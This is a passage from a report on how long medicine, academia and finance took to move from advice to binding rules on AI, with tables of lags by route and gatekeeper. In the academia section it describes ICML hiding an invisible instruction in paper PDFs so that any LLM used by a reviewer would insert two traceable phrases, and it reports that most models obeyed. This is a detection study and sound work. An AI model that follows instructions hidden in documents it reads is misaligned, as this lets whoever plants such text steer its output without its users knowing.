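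Such a change is hard to date. An injured patient has to notice that AI played a part, sue, and get as far as a written decision, but most claims settle or end earlier. The other side can spot a made-up case in a legal brief within weeks, whereas an error in an AI-drafted clinical note carries the doctor's signature and looks like any other error. Malpractice therefore has no row in the table below, although it may affect what doctors do with AI more than several of the measures listed there.

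### Lags by route

| Route | Measure | Whom it covers | Date | Lag from 30 November 2022 | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profession | AMA principles | Doctors, developers, insurers | November 2023 | 1 year | Soft guidance |
| Profession | FSMB report | State boards and doctors | April 2024 | 1 year 5 months | Soft guidance; next report due April 2027 |
| Profession | New Mexico board policy, revised | Doctors the board licenses | 21 August 2025 | 2 years 9 months | Guidance with indirect force |
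| Profession | Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | Hospitals | 17 September 2025 | 2 years 9½ months | Soft guidance; voluntary certificate |
| Agency | Law on planned changes to AI devices | Device makers | 29 December 2022 | 29 days (3 years 9 months from 2019 paper) | Binding |
| Agency | FDA guidance on decision support | Software makers | 28 September 2022 | Before ChatGPT | Soft guidance; loosened January 2026 |
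| Agency | Transparency of predictive tools | Makers of certified record software | 1 January 2025 | 2 years 1 month | Binding until 28 December 2026 |
| Agency | Non-discrimination in decision tools | Providers with federal funds | 1 May 2025 | 2 years 5 months | Binding |
| Legislature | Utah disclosure law | Licensed occupations | 1 May 2024 | 1 year 5 months | Binding; narrowed in 2025 |
| Legislature | California AB 3030 and SB 1120 | Clinics and doctors; insurers | 1 January 2025 | 2 years 1 month | Binding |
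| Legislature | Nevada and Illinois therapy laws | AI companies and therapists | July and August 2025 | 2 years 7 and 8 months | Binding |
| Legislature | Texas law on AI in diagnosis | Health practitioners | 1 September 2025 | 2 years 9 months | Binding |
| Legislature | California AB 489 | Makers and users of AI tools | 1 January 2026 | 3 years 1 month | Binding |

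## How long has academia taken?

Academia had its first binding rule on generative AI about five weeks after ChatGPT's release, nearly five months before Judge Starr's order in Dallas. Journals and conferences can move this fast because they don't need a legislature or licensing board to act. Editors can add a requirement just by changing their submission instructions, as the medical editors did in 2005 with trial registration. Enforcing the AI rules has taken much longer.

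### The first eight weeks

The earliest rule came in early January 2023 from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main meetings for AI research. It banned text written by large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, from submitted papers unless the text was part of an experiment. The organisers said they would treat suspected breaches like suspected plagiarism, but would investigate a paper only if somebody raised a concern about it.

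NISO's *Springer-Nature Sets Policy on Using ChatGPT* (2023) reports that *Nature* published its rules on LLMs on 24 January and that they covered all Springer Nature journals. Researchers may not list an LLM as an author, because a tool cannot take responsibility for the work, but they may use one if they disclose it in the paper.

*Science* went further two days later. It banned text, figures and images made by AI tools, and its editor wrote that a violation would be "scientific misconduct no different from altered images or plagiarism" (quoted in Webster University's *ChatGPT is fun, but not an author*). A misconduct finding is much more serious for an author than a rejected paper, since the journal may retract the work and inform the author's employer. By 6 February, however, authors could ask the editor for permission to use such tools, according to Wageningen University & Research's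 *Can you credit ChatGPT as a co-author?* (2023). That November, *Science* dropped the general ban and allowed AI use that authors disclose, so the strictest of the early journal rules lasted less than ten months.

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors and publishers, issued its position on 13 February 2023. COPE (2023) said an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work, declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright. Authors who use an AI tool must name it and explain how they used it. COPE cannot reject or retract a paper, so its position is soft guidance despite the word "must". In academia, as with the Texas rules on electronic discovery, the best-known guidance came after the first binding rules.

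The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), the group behind the trial registration rule, added AI to its recommendations in May 2023. That version required authors to disclose AI use in the cover letter, acknowledgements or methods section (Editage, *The ICMJE recommendations on AI*). The January 2024 update added advice on AI in peer review (ICMJE, 2024), and the 2026 update gave AI its own section (ICMJE, 2026). Under the current text, ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, failure to disclose "may be construed as misconduct in some circumstances".

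ICMJE's members required trial registration at their own journals, but on AI, ICMJE only recommends what journals "should require", so an author is bound only if the journal has adopted the text. That is now harder for outsiders to check, because in May 2025 ICMJE stopped publishing its list of journals that claim to follow the recommendations.

### Funders

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research, relies on outside scientists to judge grant proposals. In early April 2023, the neuroscientist Greg Siegle heard a colleague at a conference praise ChatGPT as a tool for drafting these reviews. A reviewer could paste in the main parts of a confidential proposal and ask for an evaluation. Siegle wrote to NIH, and his letter probably helped prompt what followed, according to Kaiser (2023) in *Science funding agencies say no to using AI for peer review*.

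On 23 June 2023, less than seven months after ChatGPT's release, NIH banned reviewers from using generative AI to analyse proposals or write critiques. *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) presents the ban as a clarification of NIH's existing confidentiality rules. The ban still counts as hardening, because it named conduct that the earlier rules had not, and NIH made every reviewer sign a revised agreement covering it.

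The National Science Foundation followed on 14 December 2023 with its *Notice to Research Community*, which barred reviewers from uploading proposals to AI tools the agency had not approved but only encouraged applicants to say whether they had used AI. British funders were also stricter with reviewers than with applicants. Several of them, including Wellcome and the government's UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), agreed a joint statement in September 2023. UKRI's policy of September 2024 bars assessors from using generative AI, and this binds them because UKRI decides who assesses. The policy mostly advises applicants to be careful. The European Commission's guidelines of March 2024 on generative AI in research are explicitly non-binding.

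NIH imposed a rule on applicants two years after it imposed one on reviewers, having found investigators using AI to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. According to University of Maine's *NIH Notice* (2025), it issued the policy on 17 July 2025. The policy took effect ten weeks later, on 25 September, two years and ten months after ChatGPT's release. Under it, NIH (2025) will not consider applications "substantially developed by AI" and will accept no more than six a year from one principal investigator. If NIH detects AI after making an award, it can withhold future money, end the grant and refer the case to the government's research integrity office.

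NIH called the AI part of the notice "guidance", but it is a binding rule because NIH refuses applications that break it. The AI rule is much less precise than the limit of six applications. The notice doesn't define "substantially", and NIH has to rely on detection software to find offenders, whereas it can enforce the other limit by counting applications. Universities have passed the duty to comply down to their staff. At the University of California, San Francisco, investigators must certify their compliance before the university will submit a proposal, according to UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*.

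Funders probably set binding rules for reviewers first because reviewers were few, worked for the funder, and had already promised confidentiality. Applicants had made no such promise, and many had good reasons to use AI, such as writing in a second language.

### Machine-learning conferences

Much AI research appears at conferences, where volunteer reviewers judge thousands of papers in a few weeks. In August 2025, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) published rules for its 2026 meeting that required authors and reviewers to disclose any use of an LLM and take responsibility for its output. By November, researchers were complaining publicly about machine-written papers and reviews, and the organisers promised to enforce the policy.

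ICLR said it had been rejecting papers without review for invented references and would do the same for extensive undisclosed AI use. The organisers used detection software only to choose which papers to examine, because it can wrongly flag innocent authors. They acted when a senior reviewer found concrete evidence. A reviewer who posted a review full of false claims could have their own submitted paper rejected. The organisers did not say at that point how many papers they had rejected.

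For its 2026 meeting, ICML offered two policies on LLM use in reviewing. Policy A banned it, while Policy B let reviewers use an LLM to understand a paper and polish their prose. ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* explains that authors could require Policy A for their own papers, but that any who also reviewed had to be willing to follow it themselves. ICML did not assign Policy A to any reviewer who had strongly preferred Policy B.

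The organisers then tested whether the Policy A reviewers kept their word. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, describe the method:

1. They built a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. The chance of any particular pair was less than one in ten billion.
2. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF, invisible to a human reader, for an LLM to include both phrases in its review.
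3. They searched the reviews for the phrases, and a person checked every match in case the reviewer was only pointing out the hidden text.

The search found 795 reviews, by 506 reviewers, that broke the rule. That is about 1 per cent of all reviews, but the total includes reviews under Policy B, so the rate among people who had promised not to use an LLM was higher. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were authors whom ICML required to review in return for submitting. ICML desk-rejected their 497 papers, about 2 per cent of all submissions, and deleted the offending reviews. It also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews were machine-written.

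Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review at 0.0001. The method is much more likely to miss violations. Most models they tried followed the hidden instruction over 80 per cent of the time, but a reviewer could rewrite the output or remove the instruction. The method was also public for almost the whole review period, and it mainly caught people who gave the file to an LLM and copied the answer. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows the organisers to share violators' names with other conferences and journals that ask.

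### arXiv

Physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists usually post their papers on arXiv, a free online repository, before journals review them. Volunteer moderators check that a submission looks like research but do not review it. In January 2023 arXiv told authors to report significant use of text-generating AI, not to list it as an author, and to take full responsibility for whatever it wrote. Nearly three years later arXiv began adding heavier restrictions, four of them within twelve months.

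On 31 October 2025, arXiv's computer science section announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that it would no longer take review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. The moderators blamed the large number of LLM-written surveys but published no figures. Antoniak (2026) tested the claim with two detection methods in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* LLM-written text was more common in review papers than in other papers. But there are far more ordinary research papers, so the estimated number of LLM-generated research papers was almost six times the number of LLM-generated reviews. The rule therefore doesn't cover most LLM-generated papers, and it could halve the number of papers in the section on computers and society.

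In January 2026 arXiv tightened its entry requirements. Authors now need an institutional email address and either earlier publications or the backing of an established user, according to 澎湃新闻 (2026), a Chinese news site that summarised a report in *Nature*.

In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computing section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that nobody checked an LLM's output. His examples included references to papers that do not exist and chatbot remarks left in the text, such as an offer to revise the summary. After the ban, an author's papers must pass peer review elsewhere before arXiv will accept them, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026). In July, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that only some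 authors would face the peer-review condition, depending on the offence, and usually only for three papers.

CERN Courier calls this enforcement rather than a new rule, since arXiv already had broad standards on content. That is fair, but before May 2026 an author could not have known that they might lose access for a year over one invented reference. If we count from the January 2023 statement, arXiv took about three years and three months to attach a specific penalty to its advice.

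Reese Richardson, a research integrity expert at Northwestern University, doubted that arXiv could apply the ban widely. He cited a study by Zhenyue Zhao and others that found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted to four repositories in 2025. He said staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals, and that authors would have little reason to check their references if staff punished only a few. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin was more positive. She saw the ban as aimed at paper mills, businesses that sell fake research papers, and said the field had many rules but few ways to enforce them. 澎湃新闻 reports that arXiv banned a group of authors in May, but gives no number.

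From 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each author to two new submissions a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) called this a stopgap. Monthly submissions had doubled in two years, reaching 40,363 in September 2026, when they generated almost 9,000 requests to staff and moderators. NIH had capped submissions per person a year earlier. Both bodies did so because they could not reliably prove who had written a text.

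Submissions did not fall at first under the cap. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported a record 42,152 in October, about 4 per cent more than in September. That is only one month, and the total might have been higher without the cap. Some of the growth must come from authors who post only one or two papers, whom the cap does not affect. Victor Galitski, a physicist at the University of Maryland, warned that co-authors could get round the cap by taking turns to submit.

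### Universities

Universities have more power over individuals than journals do, since they can fail students and dismiss professors. Some used that power quickly. On 27 January 2023 the Paris university Sciences Po banned students from using ChatGPT in written work without acknowledging it, and warned that offenders risked exclusion from the university or even from French higher education. The University of Hong Kong imposed a temporary ban that February, treating unauthorised use as potential plagiarism, but by September it was giving students access to chatbots.

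Most institutions were slower. In a UNESCO survey of more than 450 schools and universities, published in June 2023, fewer than one in ten had a policy or formal guidance on generative AI. EDUCAUSE, an American association for technology in higher education, found that 23 per cent of institutions had an acceptable-use policy covering AI in 2024 and 39 per cent in 2025.

These surveys record whether a policy exists but not whether a student can be punished under it, so they cannot show how many universities moved from advice to an enforceable misconduct rule, or when. Advice is also hard to separate from binding rules because nearly every university already punished students for handing in work that was not their own. Many universities now let instructors decide whether AI is allowed on each assignment, so the binding rule may be a sentence in a course outline that no survey counts.

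### Lags by gatekeeper

| Gatekeeper and date | Requirement | Cost of a breach | Lag from 30 November 2022 | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML, early January 2023 | No LLM text in papers | Handled like plagiarism | 5 weeks | Separate rules for reviewers by 2026 |
| Springer Nature, 24 January 2023 | No AI authors; disclose use | Journal can refuse the paper | 8 weeks | Elsevier took a similar position |
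| *Science*, 26 January 2023 | No AI text or images | Misconduct finding | 8 weeks | Eased in November 2023 |
| COPE, 13 February 2023 | No AI authors; disclose use | None of its own | Not binding | ICMJE recommendations, May 2023 |
| NIH, 23 June 2023 | No generative AI in peer review | Breach of confidentiality agreement | 6 months 3 weeks | NSF notice, December 2023 |
| NIH, 25 September 2025 | No substantially AI-written applications; six a year | Refusal, or loss of the grant | 2 years 10 months | Certificates within universities |
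| arXiv, 31 October 2025 | Prior peer review for computing surveys and position papers | Refusal | 2 years 11 months | Tighter entry rules, January 2026 |
| arXiv, May 2026 | Check LLM output | One-year ban | About 3 years 5½ months | Some bans reported, no total |
| arXiv, 1 October 2026 | Two new papers a month | Refusal or delay | 3 years 10 months | Record submissions that month |

### Do authors comply?

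*How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) summarises two research letters on manuscripts submitted to the JAMA Network and BMJ groups of medical journals. Between 3.3 and 5.7 per cent of authors disclosed using AI. Among those who did so at JAMA Network journals, 68 per cent had used it to correct or refine their language. Actual use is probably higher, because these figures leave out authors who used AI but broke the rule by not disclosing it.

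The American Association for Cancer Research ran a detector over tens of thousands of manuscripts submitted to its ten journals, where disclosing AI use was compulsory. It found AI-generated text in 23 per cent of the abstracts submitted in 2024, but fewer than a quarter of the authors had disclosed using AI. The association also banned reviewers from using LLMs in late 2023. Machine-written text in their reviews fell by half at first, then more than doubled by early 2024. A detector can be wrong about a single manuscript, but its errors would not easily produce such a fall and rebound.

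In 2025, Yongyuan He and Yi Bu examined 5,114 journals and 5.2 million papers. About 70 per cent of the journals had an AI policy, but AI-assisted writing had grown just as fast in those journals as in the rest. He and Bu also searched the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, or about one in a thousand, disclosed AI use. This understates disclosure, since some authors disclose only to the editor, on a submission form. But disclosure rules are meant to inform readers, who see only the published paper.

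The rules have not stopped invented references either. The Next Web reports an audit in *The Lancet* of 2.5 million biomedical papers. About one in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Over that period, journals were telling authors that they were responsible for everything an AI tool wrote.

The January 2023 journal rules can count as hardening even if nine in ten authors can safely ignore them. If only enforced rules counted, the rules that people obeyed best would look as if they had never become binding. The date would also depend on what editors choose to publish, and journals rarely announce why they rejected a paper. There is still a reasonable case for excluding the January 2023 rules, since a requirement that most authors can safely ignore affects conduct about as much as advice does.

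The lag for the journal rules is therefore still eight weeks, because an editor could refuse a paper under them from the first day. That lag should be read alongside the date of first known enforcement. For conference authors, enforcement came in November 2025, when ICLR confirmed its desk rejections, almost three years after ChatGPT's release. For reviewers, it came in March 2026, when ICML rejected the 497 papers.

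The later enforcement also covers less than the early rules did. *Science* banned AI text and most journals required authors to disclose it, but editors cannot reliably prove that an author broke either rule. ICLR and arXiv mostly punish authors for leaving visible evidence, such as a reference that does not exist. An author who uses an LLM for a whole paper, checks the references and does not disclose it still breaks the disclosure rules but is unlikely to be caught.

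## How long has finance taken?

Finance has few binding rules on AI, even though bank supervisors were advising banks on their computer models eleven years before ChatGPT. US supervisors kept their model guidance for fifteen years without turning it into a general rule, and in April 2026 they loosened it. Singapore's central bank has spent eight years moving from principles to detailed guidelines, which are still not binding. Apart from rules on automated trading, the earliest clearly binding rule came from Colorado, whose insurance regulator began regulating life insurers' algorithms in November 2023. That was three years and three months after state insurance commissioners agreed on AI principles, and just under a year after ChatGPT's release.

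### What the 2011 letter asked for

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, estimate future losses and spot money laundering. A bank can lose a lot of money if a model contains a mistake or staff use it for a job it was not built for. Supervisors call this model risk. On 4 April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on it. Bankers call the guidance SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted the same guidance in June 2017.

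The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) covers any quantitative method that turns data into estimates. Banks should keep an inventory of their models, including any under development or recently retired, and document each one well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand it. People with no stake in a model should validate it, even if the bank bought it from a vendor. The bank should review every model at least once a year and compare its predictions with what later happened.

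The idea behind this was "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who know enough to find a model's flaws and have enough influence to get them fixed. Suppose a bank builds a model of loan defaults from data gathered in prosperous years. The lending department likes it because it predicts few losses. A validator has to be able to show the department that its forecasts are too optimistic and get them corrected.

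### How examiners gave it force

The agencies that issued the letter attached no penalty to any of this, but they told all banks to bring their policies into line with its "supervisory expectations" and sent examiners into the banks. An examiner who found that a bank had not validated an important model could issue a Matter Requiring Attention, a written finding that the bank must correct. A bank that left such findings open risked a worse confidential rating, which can hold up a merger or a new branch. As a last resort, the agency could bring a formal action for an "unsafe or unsound" practice, a phrase in the banking statutes broad enough to cover poor control of models.

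Banks therefore treated the letter as more than advice. PRMIA's *Is Your Model Risk Management Program Mature Yet?*, a paper from a risk managers' association, said that the letter "has become a mandate" for several kinds of bank. The law firm Davis Polk writes that examiners long treated it as if it had the force of law. At a 2019 US Senate hearing, banking committee chairman Mike Crapo complained more generally that banking agencies were enforcing guidance as rules without public notice and comment. The American Bankers Association (2024), the main trade body for US banks, made the same complaint, particularly about the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

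In 2018 the agencies promised in a joint statement not to take enforcement action based on guidance. Regulatory Transparency Project's *May I Offer You Some Guidance?* notes that this left it unclear whether a Matter Requiring Attention was an enforcement action. Examiners kept issuing findings based on their reading of guidance. The Federal Reserve (2021) and the FDIC (2021) later published matching regulations, which state that guidance creates no binding legal obligations and bar examiners from criticising a bank for "non-compliance" with it.

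It is therefore debatable whether SR 11-7 was ever a binding rule. If examiners punished banks for missing an annual review, the letter was binding in practice, and the lag was the length of the first round of examinations. But any formal action had to rest on the statute, and the agencies had publicly denied that the letter was binding. On balance, it was soft guidance with unusually strong indirect force. Nobody outside the banks can say when that force began, because examination findings are confidential.

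Some models did get binding rules. When the 2011 letter came out, capital regulations already required the largest banks to validate any models of their own that they used to calculate how much capital they must hold. Rules for automated valuation models, the software that estimates what a house is worth, took much longer. Supervisors included advice on these models in their 2010 guidelines on property appraisals, and Congress ordered binding quality standards the same year. Six agencies did not finish the regulation until 2024, and it took effect on 1 October 2025, nearly fifteen years after the guidelines.

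### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies withdrew the 2011 guidance and issued a new text, SR 26-2. The OCC had already moved in this direction in 2025 by telling small banks that they did not have to validate models every year and that examiners would not criticise them merely for how often they did so, according to FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks*.

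The table sets the 2011 letter beside the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | All supervised banks, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that turn data into estimates | Complex methods only, without simple arithmetic or most rule-based software |
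| Review | Every model at least once a year | Timing depends on the model and its use |
| Inventory | Banks should maintain one | "Common industry practice" |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Outside the scope |
| Consequence of ignoring it | Not stated | No supervisory criticism |

The new letter keeps much of the substance of the 2011 one, and the agencies still describe effective challenge, independent experts and checks on vendors' products as sound practice. The biggest change is in the wording. The 2011 letter repeatedly uses "should" to set out what banks ought to do, while the new one mostly describes what good banks do. In a footnote, the agencies say they may still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk.

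The 2021 regulations had already ruled out criticism for non-compliance, so the new disclaimer changed little in law. Davis Polk nevertheless calls it a deliberate departure from how the agencies had enforced the old letter. An examiner who wants to fault a bank's validation work must now explain why it is unsafe, rather than just point to a missing annual review.

The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, called for the repeal of the old letter, SR 11-7, but the banks' own heads of model risk wanted consistent supervision to continue, according to the trade publication Risk.net (*BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say ‘no’*). After the letter was replaced, one model risk executive told Risk.net that everybody was in "a state of mass confusion" (*Hopes, fears and ‘mass confusion’*).

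### Generative AI falls outside

A second footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers a credit-scoring system that uses older machine learning, but not a chatbot that drafts letters explaining loan refusals or an agent that moves money between accounts. The footnote leaves each bank to choose suitable controls for the excluded systems through its ordinary risk management.

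How much was lost here is debatable, because the 2011 definition also fit chatbots poorly. It covered methods with quantitative output, and a chatbot produces text. Still, a bank could apply the old letter to a chatbot by analogy, and the agencies have now told banks that their model guidance does not cover chatbots. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, objects that bankers must sort out agentic AI by themselves.

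The agencies meant the gap to be temporary. In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin accompanying the new text, the agencies said they would ask the public "in the near future" for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The request was still only planned on 9 July, when the consultancy Charles River Associates published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). By early December, nearly eight months after the promise, the agencies had apparently not issued it.

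A request for information may not lead to a rule. Five federal agencies issued such a request on banks' use of AI in March 2021, as Troutman Pepper's *Banking Regulatory Agencies Seek Information on Financial Institutions’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes. Some banks worried that it would lead to rules that stifled new kinds of model, according to *Banks fear Fed crackdown on AI models*. Five years later, the same agencies had issued looser guidance and planned another request for information.

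By June 2026, examiners were already asking banks about AI during routine examinations (PYMNTS, *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI*, 2026). In October, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount* that regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks, citing six people familiar with the matter.

On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of "super intelligence", the name that a September executive order gave to AI. The framework is mainly for generative and agentic systems, which SR 26-2 leaves out (OCC, 2026). It ranks systems by what could go wrong, not by how advanced they are, so a simple program that can send payments may deserve more attention than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. It also distinguishes between a person who approves each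 action beforehand and one who watches the system and can step in.

Almost every sentence about banks in the OCC's framework uses "may" or "could". Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) confirms that the framework sets no expectations or enforceable standards for banks, but adds that it shows what examiners may consider. Compliance officers will probably prepare for examiners to raise those points, and SR 11-7 became influential in the same way. The OCC addressed the framework to its own staff, so on paper banks have even less to comply with than they did under SR 11-7 in 2011.

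State regulators did something similar in September, when their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

A group of state attorneys general asked Congress to take the opposite approach from the federal agencies on agentic AI (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). The OCC and FDIC have also adopted a joint rule on supervisory standards, and the OCC rewrote its policy on Matters Requiring Attention to fit (Compliance Alliance, *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*). In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, because they could hamper oversight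 of AI risks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). Examiners' findings gave SR 11-7 its force, so limiting those findings weakens all bank guidance.

### Singapore's eight years

In November 2018 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published voluntary principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in financial firms' use of AI and data analytics. They included justifying any use of personal attributes as inputs to decisions and giving customers a way to appeal against decisions that affected them. MAS spent the following years working with banks and insurers on methods for applying the principles.

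In November 2025, seven years after the principles, MAS consulted on guidelines for managing AI risk. It issued the final version on 7 October 2026, less than eleven months later. The guidelines cover every financial institution and every form of AI (Tan, *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector*, 2026). Boards and senior managers must be able to show who is accountable for AI risks, and firms are to manage those risks from development through to use. Firms are also accountable for AI that other companies supply (CNA, *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*, 2026). Two of the main sections apply from 7 October 2027 and two more by 7 October 2028.

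The MAS guidelines are not legally binding, despite their start dates and the phrase "take effect". MAS can also issue regulations and notices, which are binding and carry penalties. Breaking a guideline is neither an offence nor a ground for a civil penalty, but how well a firm observes it may affect MAS's overall assessment of the firm's risk, and a poor assessment can bring closer supervision. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) accurately describes the contents as "supervisory expectations", the same phrase the Federal Reserve used in 2011.

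Singapore's guidance has not become a binding rule in eight years. On the three dimensions Abbott and colleagues use, it has become much more precise, but its obligation has barely changed. A firm that ignored the 2018 principles could say they were too general to apply. From October 2027, a supervisor can check whether the firm has done specific things and mark it down if it has not.

Singapore and the United States moved in opposite directions within six months of each other. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) included all AI in its guidelines and gave firms one to two years to prepare, while the US agencies left out the newest kinds. MAS also put off agentic AI to some extent, as it plans to consult in 2027 on whether firms need further guidance on it.

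### A securities rule that never arrived

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates brokers and investment advisers, tried to make a rule without issuing guidance first. In July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release, it proposed a rule on "predictive data analytics". The SEC worried that a trading app could learn what makes a customer trade and use it to encourage trades that earn the broker money but don't benefit the customer. The rule would have required firms to look for conflicts of interest in the technology they used with investors, and to eliminate, or neutralise the effect of, any conflict that put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's.

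Brokers are used to handling many conflicts by disclosing them, but disclosure would not have been enough under the proposal. The proposal also defined the technology very broadly, to include any analytical or computational method that predicted or guided investment behaviour. Critics pointed out that this could include a spreadsheet. On 12 June 2025, under a new chairman, the SEC withdrew the proposal together with thirteen others and said that it would have to issue a new one if it wanted to act. The proposal had been pending for 22 and a half months.

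Brokers' existing duty to act in a retail customer's best interest did not change. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that the SEC oversees, has relied on duties of that kind from the start. FINRA licenses brokers and can fine or bar them, so it could write a binding rule on AI with the SEC's approval. Instead, it issued a notice in June 2024 reminding firms that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. A firm that uses a chatbot to help review its brokers' emails, for example, still has to supervise those emails properly, and its procedures should cover the tool's accuracy and reliability. FINRA said the notice created no new requirements. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued a month later, did much the same for lawyers.

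### Britain relies on the rules it has

In Britain the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how firms treat customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. The two regulators and the Bank published a discussion paper on AI in October 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT appeared. They summarised the replies a year later and proposed no AI rules.

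The FCA relies mainly on two sets of binding rules. The Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires firms to work towards good outcomes for retail customers. The other set makes named senior managers personally answerable for the parts of the business they run. If a lender's AI system treats vulnerable borrowers badly, the FCA can act against the lender, and possibly the manager, without having to show that AI was the cause. In May 2023 the PRA published principles for models that resemble the American letter of 2011. They took effect a year later for banks that use their own models to calculate capital.

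In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised this approach, saying the authorities' "wait-and-see" policy exposed consumers and the financial system to serious harm. It reported that more than three-quarters of UK financial firms were using AI. The committee wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how the consumer rules apply to AI and how much managers must know about the systems they answer for. It also wanted AI-specific stress tests, and noted that the Treasury had not yet designated any company under a law that lets regulators supervise financial firms' critical technology suppliers.

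The FCA has responded to demands for AI rules by saying that the technology changes every few months. A rule about one kind of AI system would soon be out of date, whereas a duty about customer outcomes would still apply. That is a good argument against a detailed statute, but it does not address the committee's main request, which was for guidance. A manager can be accountable for an AI system under the existing rules without knowing what the FCA would accept as reasonable care. The argument is weakest on risks to the whole financial system, because a bank could treat each customer well while depending on the same AI supplier as all its competitors.

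Britain has no binding AI rule in finance under the definitions used for the other professions. Its Consumer Duty gives customers some protection, but it is a general duty, like American lawyers' duty of competence. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, will treat credit scoring as high-risk from December 2027.

### Insurance

US states regulate insurers, and the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose members are the state regulators, drafts texts that each state may adopt or ignore. Its members agreed on principles for AI in August 2020 and adopted a model bulletin on 4 December 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release. The bulletin calls for insurers to write down how they govern AI in decisions such as pricing and claims, including AI they buy from others. It also lists the records a state regulator may request.

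About half the states had issued the bulletin by late 2025, two years after the NAIC's vote. The American Bar Association's comment on technology took nearly four and a half years to reach half the states. The bulletin spread faster at least partly because an insurance commissioner can issue one alone, while a change to lawyers' conduct rules usually needs a committee and a court.

Insurance regulators moved quickly, but the bulletin they used creates no new obligations. It explains how the commissioner reads existing laws, such as those against unfair discrimination and unfair claims handling, and the penalties come from those laws. In May 2025 an NAIC working group asked whether the states needed a model law on AI, which would bind insurers wherever a legislature enacted it. Insurers mostly opposed the idea. As in banking, the regulators turned to examination instead of a rule. They drew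 up a standard set of questions about insurers' AI systems, and about a dozen states agreed to try it out in 2026.

Colorado had already taken another route. In July 2021 its governor signed a law that bars insurers from discriminating unfairly through algorithms or outside consumer data, such as credit records or shopping habits. The legislators were worried about discrimination, not chatbots. The law left the details to the insurance commissioner, who had to consult on each type of insurance separately. He began with life insurance, and his regulation took effect on 14 November 2023, two years and four months after the governor signed the law.

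The regulation requires life insurers to keep an inventory of their algorithms and outside data, document how they test them, give senior managers responsibility and report to the regulator every year. These requirements are close to the practices in the Federal Reserve's 2011 letter on banks' models, but an insurer that neglects them can be fined or lose its licence. In October 2025 the commissioner extended the regulation to car and health insurers.

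### Lags in finance

Where no binding rule has arrived, the lag shown is the time that had passed by early December 2026.

| Subject | First guidance | Binding rule | Lag from first guidance | Lag from 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US banks' models in general | April 2011 | None; guidance loosened April 2026 | Over 15 years 8 months | Over 4 years |
| US home valuation models | December 2010 | 1 October 2025 | 14 years 10 months | 2 years 10 months |
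| Singapore, AI in finance | November 2018 | None; guidelines apply from October 2027 | Over 8 years | Over 4 years |
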